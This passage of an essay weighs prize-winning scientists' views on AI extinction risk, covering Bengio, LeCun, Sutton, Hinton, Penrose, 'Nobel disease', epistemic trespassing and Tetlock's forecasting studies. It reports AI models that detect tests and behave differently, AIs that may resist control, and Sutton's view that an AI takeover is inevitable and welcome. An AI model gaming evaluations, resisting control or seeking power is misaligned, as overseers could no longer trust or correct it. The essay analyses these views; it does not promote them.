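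LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is a large one, because developing AI consists mostly of writing software, running experiments and doing mathematics. An AI that is good at these things could help to invent the new kind of system that LeCun thinks is necessary, even if it couldn't do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Bengio's most urgent request to the companies is not to let AI they can't trust design the next generation. He calls this "the most crazy, dangerous bet" and thinks they are on course to make it.

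LeCun's doubts about language models are a reason to expect superintelligence later, not to rule it out, since he is trying to build machines that would overcome those models' limits. His confidence about what such machines would do must therefore rest on his argument about motives and his faith in engineering. The Developpez.com article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* describes his outlook as engineering optimism.

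His optimism, like his comparison with jets, assumes that AI's failures will start small and get worse slowly enough for developers to correct them. Aircraft became safe partly because engineers studied crashes and improved their designs. A crash kills a few hundred people at most, and everyone else can learn from it. The comparison fails if an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do enormous damage. Bengio worries about this because the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and then behave differently, so a good result may only show that the model detected the test. He describes the companies' habit of patching one bad behaviour after another as a game of cat and mouse that gets harder as the models get smarter.

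LeCun and Bengio both think very capable AI can be safe, and each is working on his own design. LeCun expects ordinary engineering to be enough, but Bengio thinks competition will push companies to cut corners unless governments agree on limits. Bengio has also found the leading companies too busy making small improvements to their current methods to try a different one.

### Sutton expects AI to take over

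Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for developing reinforcement learning. Journalists usually present Sutton as a sceptic. Hemmadi (2025), writing in The Logic, contrasted him with Hinton and Bengio and reported that he doesn't accept the existential-risk argument. A report on a talk he gave in China is titled *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025).

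Yet Sutton thinks humans will lose their place as the most powerful beings on Earth. He gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

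He concludes that "succession" to AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. It could go well or badly, but he encourages people to welcome it. He sees designed intelligence as the next great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He says it is "our choice" whether to think of AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He also thinks the present world is "pretty bad" and that most people have little control over it, so he is less afraid of change than someone who likes things as they are.

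So Sutton accepts that AI will displace humans and denies that this has to be bad.

Patel agreed with all four steps but not with Sutton's attitude. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to them just because they were the next generation. Patel wanted to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everybody shares, and suggested that change should at least be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with inevitable succession, because people can't meaningfully consent to something that will happen whatever they decide, though they might still have some choice about how it happens.

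The fourth step of Sutton's argument is also open to doubt. At a 2023 conference that Rifat described in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to the assumption that smarter beings exterminate less smart ones, saying that history has virtually no examples. This seems wrong if we include other species, since humans have driven many animals to extinction, usually without meaning to. But within human societies the cleverest people are seldom in charge, so intelligence doesn't always lead to power. Sutton replied to Agüera y Arcas that he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance.

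Sutton favors treating advanced AIs more like citizens than tools, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. In *The future of AI*, a talk on 10 February 2026, Sutton (2026) argued against "centralized control based on fear/safety" and for cooperation among people and machines with different goals. He told IBM in 2025 that people who treat AIs as adversaries risk building systems that have every reason to resist. This is a kind of warning about AI, but Hinton and Bengio draw a different lesson from the possibility of resistance.

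Sutton doesn't think human-level AI is far off. In the IBM interview he put the chance of it arriving at 25% within five years and 50% within fifteen. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, he said it might take five, ten or even twenty years, according to ScienceNet's Chinese-language report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026).

The answers below show why a single yes or no would misrepresent him:

| Question | Bengio | LeCun | Sutton |
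|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI become smarter than people? | Yes, perhaps within years | Yes, but not by scaling up language models | Yes, inevitably |
| Will AI take power from humans? | It might, unless people prevent it | No | Yes, or enhanced humans will |
| Would that be bad? | Yes | He doesn't expect it to happen | Not necessarily |

In a poll on whether fears of AI are exaggerated, Sutton would side with LeCun. In a poll on whether humans will lose control of their future, he would look more extreme than Hinton, who usually gives a takeover a 10 to 20% chance. The usual definition of existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control, so Sutton regards something very close to an existential catastrophe as inevitable, though he doesn't consider it a catastrophe.

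It is less clear whether he expects extinction. His hopes for cooperation suggest that he thinks humans will still be around. But he also asked Patel whether we might be like the Neanderthals, who gave way to another kind of human, and the Neanderthals died out.

### Barto and the laureates in other fields

Barto signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the two winners of the 2024 award disagree as well. He worries about systems that pursue the wrong objective, a basic difficulty of the method the two developed together. Speaking to the Financial Times after winning the award, he repeated his complaint that companies release software to the public without proper safeguards.

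Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Sutton and Barto are the Turing laureates who won for neural networks or reinforcement learning, the methods behind today's AI. Hinton, Bengio and Barto signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. LeCun rejects the fear because he thinks AI won't take over. Sutton also rejects it, but his reason is that he thinks AI will take over.

Other Turing laureates with something on record come from a wider range of fields:

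| Laureate | Award | Field | On record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Hellman | 2015 | Cryptography | Signed the 2023 sentence on extinction |
| Joseph Sifakis | 2007 | Verification | Signed the 2023 sentence on extinction |
| Andrew Yao | 2000 | Theory of computation | Co-wrote a 2024 article that lists extinction as a possible outcome |
| Judea Pearl | 2011 | Reasoning about probability and causes | Wrote in 2018 that moral robots would make many such fears irrelevant |

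Hellman and Whitfield Diffie invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Hellman has also warned about nuclear war for decades, so his signature is less surprising than one from someone who had never considered threats to civilisation.

Sifakis helped develop model checking, a way to verify automatically that a computer system can never reach a forbidden state, such as two trains on the same stretch of track. The method works best on systems that engineers can describe precisely, which is very hard to do for a large neural network.

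Cryptographers and verification researchers know a lot about whether a system can withstand a clever attacker or be proved safe. That expertise is more relevant to whether people could contain a dangerous AI than to whether AI will become superintelligent or acquire unwanted goals, the questions that divide the machine-learning pioneers.

Besides signing, Yao co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, with Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty others. They warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, and that this could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The article gives no probability. An author is responsible for an article's reasoning as well as its conclusion, but with so many authors we can't tell which sentences Yao cared about.

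Pearl, who worked out how computers can reason about uncertainty and about cause and effect, was more hopeful in *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie. He thought that people could build robots able to tell good from evil, and that once they did, many apocalyptic visions would lose their relevance. His claim is conditional and predates ChatGPT. A reader can accept it and still be very worried about robots that lack a reliable moral sense.

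Most other living Turing laureates won for work on subjects such as databases, networks, programming languages or processors. Few have a well-known position on extinction, and their silence isn't evidence either way.

### Hassabis and Jumper

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for building an AI system, so on this subject they have more in common with the Turing laureates than with most chemists.

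Hassabis signed the sentence on extinction in May 2023 as head of Google DeepMind, over a year before his Nobel. At Stanford in May 2026, he said the public is "right to be concerned" and disagreed with people in the industry who call the risks overblown, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). He thinks humanity has "little margin for error" over the next decade. His examples of danger were mostly misuse, such as designing pathogens or launching cyberattacks. In an essay that July, he wrote that artificial general intelligence was probably only a few years away and called for urgent action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* (2026).

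When an interviewer at an Axios summit asked Demis Hassabis for his p(doom), he answered that it was "non-zero" (Developpez.com, *Demis Hassabis parle de « Probabilité non nulle de désastre »*). This adds almost nothing, because his signature already implied that he thought the risk was above zero.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind's operations, as Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division* reported. Hassabis said he wanted time for long-term strategy and science. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, connected the change with delayed models and the loss of senior staff. The change should not be read as a protest about safety, and Hassabis is still a company insider.

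Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Gulf News' *The AI talent war just escalated* noted that Anthropic emphasises AI safety, but we can't infer his views on extinction risk from his choice of employer. He might have gone there because he is worried, or because he wants to do science with powerful models. He has no well-known position, so a fair list would leave him out.

### Whether money biases what they say

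Several of these people have a financial or professional interest in what the public believes about AI. Critics of the AI companies often assume that this interest encourages people to exaggerate the danger. A company that warns that its product is terribly powerful also advertises it, and strict laws may hurt small competitors more than large companies. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* describes how this might work, with companies spreading panic and asking Congress to intervene, and the resulting laws smothering startups and open-source developers.

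LeCun seems to think the warnings are sincere but bad for business. He told Forlini that telling people AI could kill them all is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. If LeCun is right on both points, commercial interest is a poor explanation for the warnings.

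Bengio thinks the bias runs the other way. He told Goldman that people at AI companies are prone to what psychologists call "motivated cognition", in which they don't let themselves think anything that threatens their self-image. He said he had done this himself, avoiding the thought that his research might be dangerous until he began to wonder whether his children would have a future.

The head of an AI laboratory may well have a reason to believe both that AI is dangerous and that it is manageable. The belief that best justifies running a laboratory is that AI is very dangerous in other people's hands and much safer in one's own, since it wouldn't matter who built a harmless AI first, and nobody should build one that was bound to kill everyone. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Hassabis, described how often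 people have started companies because of this belief. Hassabis met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture on safety. The founders of OpenAI wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic wanted to be safer than OpenAI. These founders therefore seem to have feared AI before they made their fortunes from it, which is evidence that they didn't invent the fear to sell chatbots, but not that their judgment about their own laboratories is sound.

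The sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company will benefit if investors decide that language models are a dead end, and laws that slow AI research could hurt it. Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab, which wants to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). In a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*), he argues that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, as one would expect the founder of a rival approach to say. But both men formed their views earlier. LeCun was making his argument about motives in 2019, and Sutton was urging people not to resist AI successors in 2023.

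Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, also needs money. Its backers include the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, which both fund work on existential risk, and the Gates Foundation. He changed his mind before he received their money, so it can't have caused the change, but it may make it harder for him to change his mind again.

Comparing people who have a stake in AI with people who don't is more useful than guessing at motives. Barto and Hellman are retired professors, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. All three signed the sentence on extinction, so commercial interest can't be the main reason laureates take the risk seriously. It can't fully explain the doubters either, since Roger Penrose rejected the idea of an AI takeover in the 1990s and had no stake in an AI company.

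## Nobel disease and judgment outside one's field

A laureate with no financial stake in a question can still be badly wrong about it. Some Nobel Prize winners embrace scientifically unsound ideas, usually outside their field, a pattern informally called "Nobel disease." If it is common, a laureate's warning about extinction might deserve no more weight than anyone else's.

The surgeon David Gorski used the term "Nobel disease" in 2008, when writing about the chemist Linus Pauling and vitamin C. This is the earliest use cited in *Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2020). Eleftherios Diamandis called the condition "Nobelitis" in a 2013 journal article, and thought that universal praise can make laureates surer of what they already believe.

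In *The Nobel Disease*, a shorter account for a magazine, the same four psychologists (Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2020) call an idea "weird" if it is highly implausible given what scientists know, essentially all experts reject it, and it rests mostly on anecdotes or uncorroborated evidence. They count only laureates who held such an idea with considerable conviction, because wondering whether telepathy exists is not irrational.

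### Why it might happen

Flattery is the most obvious cause. *The Nobel Disease* (Kean, 2025) recounts that Milton Friedman, who won the economics prize in 1976, found the attention "flattering, but also corrupting". He said people had asked him about everything from a cure for the common cold to the value of a letter signed by John F. Kennedy. Paul Nurse, who shared the medicine prize in 2001, had noticed that journalists now took him seriously on subjects he knew little about, and he warned later winners against "believing you are expert in almost everything". Journalists will interview a laureate about an odd theory of autism that an ordinary professor might share only with a few colleagues.

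Other causes have to do with the kind of person who wins. Great discoveries often look wrong at first, so future laureates need the confidence to persist when colleagues doubt them. Kean suggests that laureates who succeeded this way find the habit hard to drop, even when their colleagues are right.

Intelligence protects people from bias less than one might expect. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite research in which general intelligence was largely unrelated to most of the biases psychologists measure. They think this is because intelligence tests measure how well people can think when they try their hardest, while tests of bias measure how people usually think. A laureate who already feels certain about a question may not think very hard about it.

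Fame can also help a scientist get round referees and avoid criticism. Louis Ignarro, who shared the 1998 medicine prize, published a mouse study of a dietary supplement's ingredients in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. As a member, he could submit it without peer review, and he didn't disclose his financial ties to the company that sold the supplement. Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 medicine prize for discovering HIV, published his claim that diluted DNA emits electromagnetic waves in a journal he had founded and edited, which accepted it within two days. William Shockley, who shared the 1956 physics prize for the transistor, tried to get the Academy to publish his racist theories, and as a member he had certain rights there, according to *The Nobel Disease* (2020), an editorial in Skeptical Inquirer.

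The British astronomer Martin Rees has an explanation based on age rather than prizes. He said scientists rarely do their best work in old age, so they can become administrators, do mediocre research in their own field, or move into fields they haven't mastered. If he is right, elderly scientists who never won a prize should behave in much the same way.

### Pauling, Mullis and Josephson

Linus Pauling won the 1954 chemistry prize for explaining how atoms bond, and later the peace prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1941 he treated his kidney disease with a special diet and vitamin supplements, and when he improved, he credited the supplements. By 1970 he was claiming that 1,000 milligrams of vitamin C a day would reduce the incidence of colds by 45%. He reportedly took at least 12,000 milligrams a day, 200 times the recommended amount.

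Pauling then turned to cancer. He and a colleague, Ewan Cameron, gave 100 patients with advanced cancer 10,000 milligrams of vitamin C a day and compared them with 1,000 patients from the same hospital who had not received it. The treated patients lived three to four times as long. But Pauling and Cameron had not matched the two groups for age, stage of cancer or general condition, so the treated patients may have been healthier to begin with. The Mayo Clinic later ran three double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real treatment, and found no benefit. Pauling dismissed the results. According to *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019), he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, while manufacturers of vitamin C paid for his campaign. He may have been partly right about colds. Kean says vitamin C doesn't prevent them but possibly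 makes them shorter and milder.

Kary Mullis shared the 1993 chemistry prize for inventing the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a tiny amount of DNA billions of times. In his 1998 autobiography he denied that HIV causes AIDS, partly because he thought the virus was barely detectable in people who had the disease. Scientists had already shown conclusively that HIV causes AIDS, and laboratories were using PCR to detect the virus's genetic material. He also believed in astrology, and complained that psychologists rejected it without testing it. Mullis once called the prize "a license to be an expert in lots of things", provided the winner did the homework, a sensible condition that he didn't meet on HIV.

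Brian Josephson shared the 1973 physics prize for predicting, as a doctoral student at Cambridge, how a current would pass through a thin barrier between two superconductors. In the late 1960s he became a follower of the founder of transcendental meditation, and he later set up a project at Cambridge on the relation between mind and matter. In 2001 he wrote that quantum theory might help explain telepathy. He has also supported "water memory", the idea that water can keep some effect of a substance after the substance has been diluted away, which homeopaths use to explain their remedies.

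Josephson also defends cold fusion, the discredited claim that nuclear reactions can take place at room temperature. Many laboratories tried to reproduce it and failed, but he argued that this wasn't conclusive because effects in materials are sometimes hard to reproduce. He knows a lot about materials, and this is true in general, but the same argument could excuse almost any failed experiment.

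Pauling, Josephson and Mullis all kept their beliefs after other scientists had produced strong evidence against them. The prize can't have started all of these interests and beliefs, because Pauling was crediting vitamins with his recovery 13 years before his first Nobel, and Josephson took up meditation several years before his. The men also weren't always far outside their own fields. Josephson's beliefs about cold fusion were close to his own subject, and Mullis misjudged a virus that his own technique could detect.

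### What the cases can show

A collection of striking cases can show that something happens, but not how often. Basterfield and colleagues admit that anyone can cherry-pick such cases, and that the data needed to show whether laureates make more of these errors than other scientists probably don't exist. They offer their own cases only as "existence proofs" that a brilliant scientist can be irrational.

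In *Nobelprissjukan* (Folkvett, 2020), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson noted that Basterfield and colleagues name 16 of the just over 600 people who have won a science Nobel. That is 2.7%, which he didn't consider high given how widespread such ideas are in society. But nobody has searched the lives of all 600 with equal care, so 16 is a minimum. The total also varies between lists. The same four psychologists name 21 people in their book chapter. A 2024 copy of the page *Nobel disease* on RationalWiki, a volunteer-written website opposed to pseudoscience, lists 33, including Albert Einstein for endorsing a psychic.

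A better test would compare laureates with similar scientists who didn't win. Researchers have done this for lifespan and found that winners live about two years longer than people who were only nominated. They could compare the two groups' beliefs in the same way, but a fair comparison would be hard because newspapers report laureates' odd remarks more often than other scientists'.

The lists also leave out the times when laureates ventured outside their field and were right. Pauling, a chemist, worked out the genetic basis of sickle-cell anaemia, and nobody calls that Nobel disease. Tu Youyou shared the 2015 medicine prize for a malaria drug she found by testing traditional Chinese herbal remedies, an approach that might have looked like quackery if it had failed. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor made a similar point in Mind Matters (2020), replying to Basterfield and colleagues that thinking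 outside the box isn't a disease. He is right that unconventional ideas sometimes advance science, but this doesn't support an idea that has already failed good tests.

Nobel disease shows that a laureate's belief doesn't guarantee a claim is true, but it isn't evidence that a particular laureate's unusual view is false. Rejecting Hinton's warning because Pauling was wrong about vitamin C would be as lazy as accepting it because Hinton won a prize.

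### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term "epistemic trespassing" is more exact than "Nobel disease" and doesn't depend on prizes. It describes experts in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack expertise. By his definition, expertise requires both enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Trespassing is therefore different from being wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even though many of his views were mistaken, and a trespasser can be right, though only by luck.

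Ballantyne thinks trespassing is very common, because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, when the dinosaurs died out. Palaeontologists, geologists, climate scientists and oceanographers all know something relevant, but none can settle it alone.

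Someone who realises they are trespassing should become less confident, unless they have a good defence. Ballantyne considers three defences. The other field may have nothing useful to contribute, which is why an astronomer needn't study astrology before rejecting it. The trespasser's own evidence may be conclusive, although it would then be odd for everyone else to still disagree. Or the trespasser's skills may transfer to the new field.

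Ballantyne expects the last defence, that skills transfer from one field to another, to be among the most popular, and he uses research on learning to question it. In one experiment, schoolboys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. The experimenters had taught some of them how water bends light, which makes the target appear to be somewhere else. When the experimenters changed the depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit the target than the others did. Their knowledge transferred, but the two tasks were almost the same, and psychologists have found much less evidence that skills transfer between very different tasks. A trespasser also has no track record in the new field. Ballantyne compares trespassers to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without ever having studied it, and whom we would want to hear play jazz before accepting the claim.

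He thinks experts can still speak about other subjects. They can study the other field, or work with somebody who knows it, which he calls a "right of way". They can also make conditional claims, of the form "if the biologists are right about this, then that follows".

His critics mostly think he draws the boundaries too firmly. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith described the paper as a long argument that people should stay in their intellectual lane, and asked who gets to decide where the lanes are. That description is a bit unfair, since the paper allows some trespassing. But who decides is a real problem, because a group of researchers could claim a question as their own and dismiss every outsider as a trespasser. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most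 philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to, and how.

*What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, a 2021 paper, argues that the wrong in speaking outside one's field lies in using one's authority as an expert on people who can't tell that it doesn't apply. This fits headlines about laureates well, because most readers learn from "Nobel Prize winner" that the speaker is very clever, but not in which field.

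### Whose field is extinction risk?

The risk of extinction from AI is about as hybridized as a question can be. The argument about loss of control requires answers to at least five smaller questions, and different people know about each of them:

| Question | Relevant fields | Prize-winners with relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Can people build AI much smarter than themselves? | Machine learning | Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Sutton, Barto, Hassabis |
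| Would it pursue goals that people don't want? | Machine learning | The same people |
| Could it get past attempts to contain it? | Security, verification | Hellman, Sifakis |
| Could it kill everyone? | Biology, medicine, nuclear strategy | Some laureates in medicine and chemistry |
| Would companies and governments fail to stop it in time? | Economics, politics | Some laureates in economics |

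No laureate's prize covers all five questions in the table. Suppose a machine-learning expert correctly puts the chance of a yes at 80% for the first question and, given that yes, 50% for the second. The chance of both is 40%. Suppose the expert knows only that each of the other three has a 10% to 90% chance of a yes, given the answers before it. The chance of extinction by this route could then be anywhere from 0.04% (0.4 × 0.1³) to 29% (0.4 × 0.9³), so even perfect knowledge of machine learning would leave almost all of the disagreement unresolved.

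Machine learning still matters more than the other four fields, because a firm no to either of the first two questions rules out this route to extinction, whatever economists think. Experts who answer no are as qualified as those who answer yes, so the table supports LeCun's authority as much as Hinton's.

### Hinton

No prominent writer seems to have accused Hinton of Nobel disease. He would be a poor example, because Basterfield and colleagues apply the term only when essentially all experts reject the laureate's idea, and two other winners of the Turing Award for work on machine learning signed the same one-sentence statement on extinction. He also began warning about AI before he won his Nobel.

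In *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI*, published in Disconnect, the technology critic Paris Marx came close to accusing Hinton of trespassing, though without using that term or "Nobel disease". Marx accepts that Hinton helped to advance his field, but thinks his warnings could distract people from harm to workers and the wider society. Marx also brought up the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to see human traits in computer programs, named after a 1960s chatbot that didn't understand what its users typed. The complaint about distraction may be fair, but Hinton could be right about extinction even if people should worry more about jobs. The ELIZA effect is a better objection to his views on what AI experiences than to his argument about subgoals, which doesn't require a machine to have human traits.

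Hinton's expertise covers some of his claims about AI better than others. The headline of a report by Lichtenberg (2026), *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, contains three: that AI systems are new beings, that they will be much smarter than us, and that this will happen soon. Whether they will be much smarter than us is mostly a question about machine learning, which he is as qualified to answer as anyone alive. How soon also depends on money, chips and politics. Whether they are new beings is partly a philosophical question. In June 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026) that he believes today's AI models are "already conscious", while Penrose, also a physics laureate, thinks no computer can be. Knowing how a network learns doesn't settle whether it experiences anything, and nobody has a test that would.

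Hinton also makes political judgments. In his first interview after the prize, with Nobel Prize Outreach, he praised the biologists who met at Asilomar and agreed how to handle the dangers of their research. He expected such an agreement to be much harder for AI researchers to reach, because AI has many more practical applications. That seems plausible, but inventing the Boltzmann machine doesn't make him an authority on how researchers reach such agreements.

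In the same interview he called himself someone who "doesn't really know what field he's in". This is a fair description, since he set out to understand the brain, and it makes the limits of his expertise hard to define. He follows some of the philosophers' advice, though he may not have read it. He lowers his own estimate of the danger out of respect for colleagues who disagree, which is the sort of deference Levy and Varley ask for, and he has made one of his forecasts conditional on somebody building superintelligence.

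But he also said the medal would be useful when he talked about AI risks because it would "make people take me more seriously", according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm*. The extra attention is reasonable when he explains how neural networks learn, but when he talks about what governments will do, it is the problem Nurse described.

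### Penrose

RationalWiki lists Penrose as a case of Nobel disease for "quantum consciousness", but his theory is decades older than his prize. Most scientists reject the theory, and PBS's *Was Penrose Right?* says that most have treated it as a "cute eccentricity". Even so, Penrose fits the definition badly, because he argues for the theory from mathematics and physics rather than anecdotes, and other scientists can check it.

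Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum effects in the brain's microtubules on which Penrose and Hameroff's theory relies would break down within 100 quadrillionths of a second, far too fast to play a role in thought. Penrose and Hameroff point to vibrations that scientists in Japan reported finding in microtubules in 2013. Tegmark's objection looks strong, but this is an ordinary scientific dispute about an unlikely theory, unlike Mullis's astrology.

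The charge of trespassing fits him better. Penrose is an expert on quantum mechanics and a very good mathematician, but not a neuroscientist. Stephen Hawking, his old collaborator, once wrote, "I get uneasy when people, especially theoretical physicists, talk about consciousness", as Nautilus reported. (Hawking, a theoretical physicist, didn't let that kind of unease stop him from writing about AI.)

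Penrose might claim Ballantyne's right of way into another field, because a colleague helped him. He knew nothing about microtubules when he published his first book on the mind, and Hameroff wrote to tell him about them. They later published together, and *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) set out the theory in a scientific journal. But the right of way holds only if the colleague is a good guide to what the other field knows. Few neuroscientists share Hameroff's view, so his agreement should reassure Penrose less than a sceptic's would.

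Penrose's argument about mathematical understanding is within his competence, even if it fails. But his conclusion that computers will never take over also depends on what machines without understanding will be able to do and how they will behave, and he has no special knowledge of that.

### A cosmologist who signs

The cosmologist John Mather, who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, is speaking within his expertise when he says that the known laws of nature allow general AI. He knows about as much as any other well-informed reader about how soon it will arrive.

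Nobel disease is plainly the wrong term for Mather's signature, since many computer scientists signed the same text. It isn't obviously trespassing either. Ballantyne allows that people outside a field can reasonably accept what its experts tell them, and a citizen doesn't need to be an expert to want something banned. If Mather signed because he trusts Hinton and Bengio, he acted sensibly, but then his signature is evidence that they persuaded an intelligent man, not a separate finding about AI. It is misleading only when a campaigner presents it as an expert's judgment. A cosmologist who dismissed the subject as science fiction should be treated the same way.

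## How much weight a laureate's estimate deserves

People who cite laureates on extinction risk seldom explain why the names should persuade anyone. Their argument seems to have four premises:

1. A Nobel Prize or a Turing Award marks unusual ability.
2. That ability bears on whether AI could cause human extinction.
3. People with that ability forecast well.
4. Laureates form their opinions independently of each other.

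If all four premises are true, a warning from several laureates is strong evidence that the risk is serious. Sceptics who cite Yann LeCun or Roger Penrose rely on the same premises.

Few people dispute that the prizes mark ability, but how relevant that ability is to AI risk depends on the laureate. Geoffrey Hinton knows far more than a cosmologist about what neural networks can learn. Even someone who knows a subject thoroughly, though, can be bad at predicting what will happen in it. And if ten laureates all trust the same colleague, their signatures may reflect only that colleague's judgment.

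### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years checking experts' predictions about politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he analysed more than 82,000 predictions by 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, some of them outside the expert's own area.

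Most questions had three possible answers. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives two typical examples: whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The experts divided ten points among the answers, so seven points meant a 70% chance. With thousands of predictions, Tetlock could check whether things experts called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

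The experts did badly. Tetlock called them "pretty seriously overconfident" in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Lehrer, who also interviewed him, reported that on average they picked the right answer less than 33% of the time, so random guessing would have beaten most of them. But an expert's guess is still better than other people's. Collins pointed out in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that non-experts did even worse, though simple algorithms did better than the experts.

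Tetlock's most awkward finding for anyone who cites laureates is that the more famous experts were, the worse they forecast. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) describes this as the only consistent difference he found between good and bad forecasters. Louis Menand's review of Tetlock's book, as quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, adds that accuracy also fell as self-confidence rose and, beyond a certain point, as knowledge deepened.

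Tetlock's pundits become well known partly by making bold predictions in public, because the media and audiences like confident experts, whereas laureates become well known for research. So Tetlock's finding probably applies less to who wins prizes than to which winners get quoted. A laureate who gives a 10 to 20% chance of extinction, or who isn't worried "at all", makes a better headline than one who has no idea, so a reader who knows laureates only from the news sees the more confident ones. Hinton is an odd case, because he gets quoted for a number he himself calls a wild guess.

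Tetlock's later research was more encouraging. In a project sponsored by the US intelligence community, he found that it is possible to identify good forecasters and make them better. The best became known as superforecasters because of their record of accurate predictions, which is more relevant to forecasting than a prize for a discovery.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on particular dangers. They made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

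The tournament was meant to bring experts and superforecasters to similar answers by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how the two groups still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both figures are well below Hinton's usual range.

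Nobody can score those two forecasts yet. But 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares them with the predictions. Four were about AI:

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
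| Its score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than happened, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results are closely related, since all of them depend on how fast AI improved after 2022. If we treat them as a single surprise and use the averages, the experts gave it only about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were unrelated, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, which gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. That ratio of 65 to 1 would be strong evidence for trusting the experts about AI.

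The experts' advantage on AI also didn't extend to the other subjects. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

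The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps people tend to expect fast progress in the technology they work on, and in AI they happened to be right. If so, a laureate who helped to invent modern AI might overestimate how soon it will be powerful, for good or ill.

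Two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, beat the typical participant. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. An algorithm that assumes no change would also do very well at predicting human extinction, because it would be wrong only in the year extinction happened.

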